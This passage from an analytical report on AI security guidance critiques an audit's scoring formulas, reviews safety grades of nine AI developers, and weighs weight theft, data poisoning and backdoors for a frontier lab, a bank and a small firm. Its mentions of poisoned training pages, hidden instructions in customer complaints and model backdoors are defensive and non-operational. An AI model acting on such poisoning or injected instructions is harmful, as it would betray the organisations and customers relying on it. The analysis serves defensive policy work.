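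The researchers rated each concern by how likely and how severe the harm would be. They then calculated a "compliance-security gap":

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns × 100

According to the abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed, and 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. But the formula gives the share of the researchers' identified flaws that they rated high, not the share of risks left unaddressed or unresolved. A document with one flaw, rated high, would therefore score worse (a gap of 100%) than a document with 100 flaws, half of them rated high (a gap of 50%).

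The published percentages also don't match the paper's own counts.

| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Gap from these counts | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

By these counts, the three documents are nearly equal. In its discussion, the paper gives NIST's gap as 56.41%, a third figure for the same quantity. One of the paper's tables also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

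Two of the other scores are no better. The researchers calculated each cause of concern's share of the total risk, with ambiguous wording being one such cause, and then averaged the shares. Shares of a total add up to 1, so their average depends only on how many there are. ALTAI's concerns had three causes and those of the other documents had four, so the averages were 0.33 and 0.25 regardless of what the documents contained. The researchers treat this result as a finding about ALTAI.

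The score for exposure to attack mostly measures whether the concerns have the same cause. ALTAI has the highest score, 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns were about poorly defined processes. If all 28 had been about that, it would have scored 1, even if they were all trivial.

The researchers agreed closely with one another, and four outside experts checked some of the concerns, mainly the most serious ones. A concern the experts reviewed was kept only if at least three of them agreed with it. This makes the list of concerns more reliable than the scores. The researchers attributed 93 of the 136 concerns to poorly defined processes or ambiguous wording. NIST's framework, for example, refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The list is therefore decent evidence that the three documents are often too general to act on.

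The audit is weaker evidence about missing threats, because auditors looking for dangerous passages may find nothing to mark when a document omits a subject. The three documents are also easy to criticise because none is mainly a security guide. The paper acknowledges this but argues that many organisations use them as security guides.

The researchers had called the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce. The experts corrected them, saying that an organisation can document each consultation and an auditor can then ask for the record. Much of the vague advice on poisoning could become checkable in the same way. For example, a regulator could ask a firm for a dated list of its data sources, because it can't easily verify that the firm considered where its data came from.

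### Does anyone follow the advice?

CSET counted recommendations, West and colleagues matched them, and the audit checked their wording for flaws. None of this work involved visiting a company to see which safeguards it used. CoSAI says that most organisations have "limited visibility into their AI systems", with models hidden within departments and dependencies left unrecorded. It gives no figure or source for this claim, but if the claim is true, most organisations lack the inventory that Google's framework recommends.

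Microsoft gave a sample size for its 2020 interviews, but the sample was small: 5 of 28 organisations understood attacks on machine learning. Even if Microsoft had chosen the organisations at random, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 37%. The interviews also predate Google's framework, the joint guidelines and RAND's security levels, so they can't show whether any of these changed what companies do.

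They do show why a survey should ask about actions, since every organisation called security important but few were ready to assign staff to it. Better questions would be when the company last compared a model file with its published hash, how many people can read the weights, and whether it could name every source of its training data. A company that answers the last question with a general yes, rather than a document, probably has no inventory of its data.

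The most direct evidence on poisoning defences is that the publishers of six image datasets added hashes after Carlini and his colleagues contacted them, while three newer datasets came out without hashes. The sample is small and covers publishers rather than the companies that train on the data, but the researchers could see what the publishers had done instead of asking them. The evidence suggests that a personal warning about a specific flaw has more effect than a published recommendation, at least for a safeguard this easy to add.

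### What the laboratories' grades measure

More information is available about the developers of the largest models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine of them on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts awarded the grades from public evidence and a company questionnaire, using material available up to 3 June 2026.

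| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | No |

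These grades cover safety broadly, including the treatment of whistleblowers, military uses and plans for preventing a catastrophe. No indicator has weight theft or data poisoning in its title. The closest ones cover rewards for people who report flaws, protection against fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, and how a company's safety framework handles the risks it has identified. A developer could publish thorough tests of its models and earn a respectable grade while keeping the weights on a badly guarded server.

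The index also rewards openness, which isn't quite the same as good practice. The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire have the four lowest overall scores. They may well be the least careful, but they also gave the reviewers less evidence, and answering is itself one of the indicators. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't separate out the part of a grade that concerns security.

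Whether a company signed the EU's voluntary code of practice is a poor predictor of its grade. Mistral signed and came last, while Meta refused and came fourth. The grades cover much more than the code, so Mistral's low grade doesn't prove that it broke its promises, but a list of signatories can't replace evidence of what companies do.

The findings on safety frameworks are more relevant to security, because developers use these documents to commit to protecting model weights. The Future of Life Institute reports that the frameworks have become fuller as legal deadlines approach, but that some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if they came close to certain dangers. Because companies write their own frameworks, they could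 also revise their commitments to protect weights.

Of the three main publishers of security guidance (Microsoft, Amazon and Google), only Google is among the nine companies whose conduct the index grades. Its grade applies to Google DeepMind, not to the cloud business that gives the advice.

### A frontier laboratory

Whether company guidance fills the gap depends on who needs it. A frontier laboratory has thousands of valuable chips, a large security staff and weights that a hostile state might want to steal. It gains little from advice to restrict access and keep an inventory. RAND's security levels are more demanding than any of the cloud companies' lists, and the laboratory's own researchers may know more about poisoning than the people who write the guidance.

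The laboratory can't get what it lacks from another company's document. Gekker and colleagues write that laboratories face threats from states "that exceed what any single company can address alone". They want governments to share classified intelligence about attackers, help vet staff with sensitive access, and pay for security that makes no commercial sense for one firm.

Vetting is an example of a problem that better guidance wouldn't solve, whoever published it. A laboratory can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it usually can't learn that the applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer. A government might know, but may not be allowed to tell a private employer.

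Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on outsiders, so the laboratory has too little reason to pay for the strongest protection. A subsidy or a legal duty would change that, but publishing a good control list doesn't. The dispute over binding rules is partly about whether such a duty would do more harm than good.

### A bank that rents a model

Suppose a bank uses a cloud company's language model to read customers' complaints and suggest refunds. The bank never sees the model's training data and doesn't hold the weights. Its main worries are that the model will reveal one customer's details to another, follow instructions hidden in a complaint, or recommend refunds it shouldn't.

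Company guidance is strongest here, because the cloud provider knows its own products and the bank's engineers can apply the advice directly. Amazon's rule that a chatbot should pass on the logged-in customer's identity would stop the model from looking up another customer's account. Google's guidance names the service to open and the setting to change. A government agency could hardly keep such instructions up to date for every cloud product.

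CoSAI adds that banks using language models need checks on outputs, classification of data, and a record of decisions, none of which ordinary software ever required of them. For the refunds, an output check could reject any amount larger than the customer had paid. Staff would use the classification to see which records they may put into a prompt. The record would hold the model's version, the complaint, the suggestion and what the bank then did.

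The record matters most after something goes wrong. CoSAI points out that a company that has contained a compromised model must still work out which decisions the model influenced. If the provider reports that one version of its model was faulty for three weeks, a bank with complete records can find every refund that version suggested. A bank that stored only the final decisions would have to review all of them, including those made without a model.

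The bank still can't verify what happens on the provider's side. CoSAI suggests asking suppliers how they handle versions of open-source models, what they do when a model produces harmful output, and whether they can supply a document describing the model's limits. None of these questions covers how the supplier looks for poisoned data. Crichton and colleagues recommend contract terms on security and liability, and testing candidate models side by side. Neither is likely to reveal a backdoor, though a contract could entitle the bank to compensation for one.

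Weight theft is mostly the provider's problem, unless the bank has fine-tuned the model on its customers' records. The fine-tuned weights may then contain traces of those records, so the bank needs to know who can copy the weights.

### A small firm with an open model

By contrast, the hypothetical 300-employee firm that fine-tunes an open model to filter spam holds the weights and training data itself. Nobody else can protect them, and the firm has few people to do the work. In the earlier comparison of four documents, most of the advice on its security concerns was too general for it to use.

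Collecting more advice in one place has not made this much easier. CSET wrote its 2025 framework because many organisations lack the time and expertise to decipher the guidance. Its follow-up divides the steps among 19 functional teams, from strategy to physical security. In a firm of this size, one engineer may have to do the work of several of these teams. If that engineer spent half an hour on each of the 1,225 linked resources, the reading would take about 15 working weeks. CSET says most readers need only part of the guide, but the engineer still has to decide which part.

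The labels can also mislead. The Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 guidelines describe a "model provider" as an organisation that develops, trains and distributes "foundational or fine-tuned" models. If the firm supplies its filter to customers, it could fall into the same category as OpenAI, with controls in 18 areas to consider. The category makes sense because both shape weights that others rely on. But a firm that works through the list in order may spend its first month on audit procedures before it gets to the downloaded file.

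The most useful instructions for the firm are short. Government guidance recommends opening the downloaded model on an isolated machine and recording when and where the firm scraped each page. Microsoft's guidance recommends rounding the filter's scores, and Microsoft's research offers a way to scan the model for backdoors. An engineer could do most of this within days. Company guidance fills only a small part of the firm's gap, but company research may fill more if the firm can get and run the tools.

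This firm would benefit more from a good selection of existing resources than from another framework. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a curated public collection of trusted security tools and guidance first for cost-effectiveness. CSET's guide partly meets this need, but its researchers stopped collecting resources in late 2025. Someone would have to maintain the collection and, just as importantly, remove advice that experiments had superseded.

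### Incidents that other companies don't hear about

The same experts ranked sharing information about incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues describe trusted channels through which laboratories, other companies and governments would exchange threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons. The paper's disclosure lists the recommendations that match one contributor's commercial services. Incident sharing isn't among them, so that conflict of interest matters less here than for audits.

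Company guidance can't replace a system for sharing records of attacks, because each company knows mainly about the attacks on itself. With shared records, guidance writers could base ratings, such as Microsoft's 2021 estimate of the likelihood of poisoning, on what had happened across the industry. They could also see which defences had failed and stop recommending them.

The same lack of experience limits response plans. CoSAI asks how a company would know that a model was poisoned, and how it would contain it. Companies know how to disconnect an infected laptop, but they can't block an attack that arrives as ordinary language in the same way. CoSAI suggests limiting access to the model, filtering its outputs and keeping the prompts and answers as evidence. Reports from companies that had tried these measures would show how well they work.

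The existing channels for reporting AI incidents are incomplete. Crichton and colleagues can only advise organisations to report them "as channels are created". California and the EU now require some large developers to report incidents to the authorities, but those reports don't automatically reach other companies that might face the same attack.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about attacks, since a report may embarrass them, alarm their customers, help somebody to sue or show attackers which methods worked. A sharing scheme could reduce these risks by passing on only what others need to search their own systems, such as the hash of a malicious model file, the addresses of poisoned pages or the pattern of a group of fake accounts. Whoever runs the scheme could keep the reporting company's name confidential.

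Suppose a developer discovers 250 poisoned pages on a forum and circulates their addresses. Any other developer that had recorded the sources of its training data could check within minutes whether it had trained on those pages. The 300-employee firm would benefit as much as a frontier laboratory, and it wouldn't need any skill in detecting poison. A developer without such records couldn't tell whether the warning applied to it.
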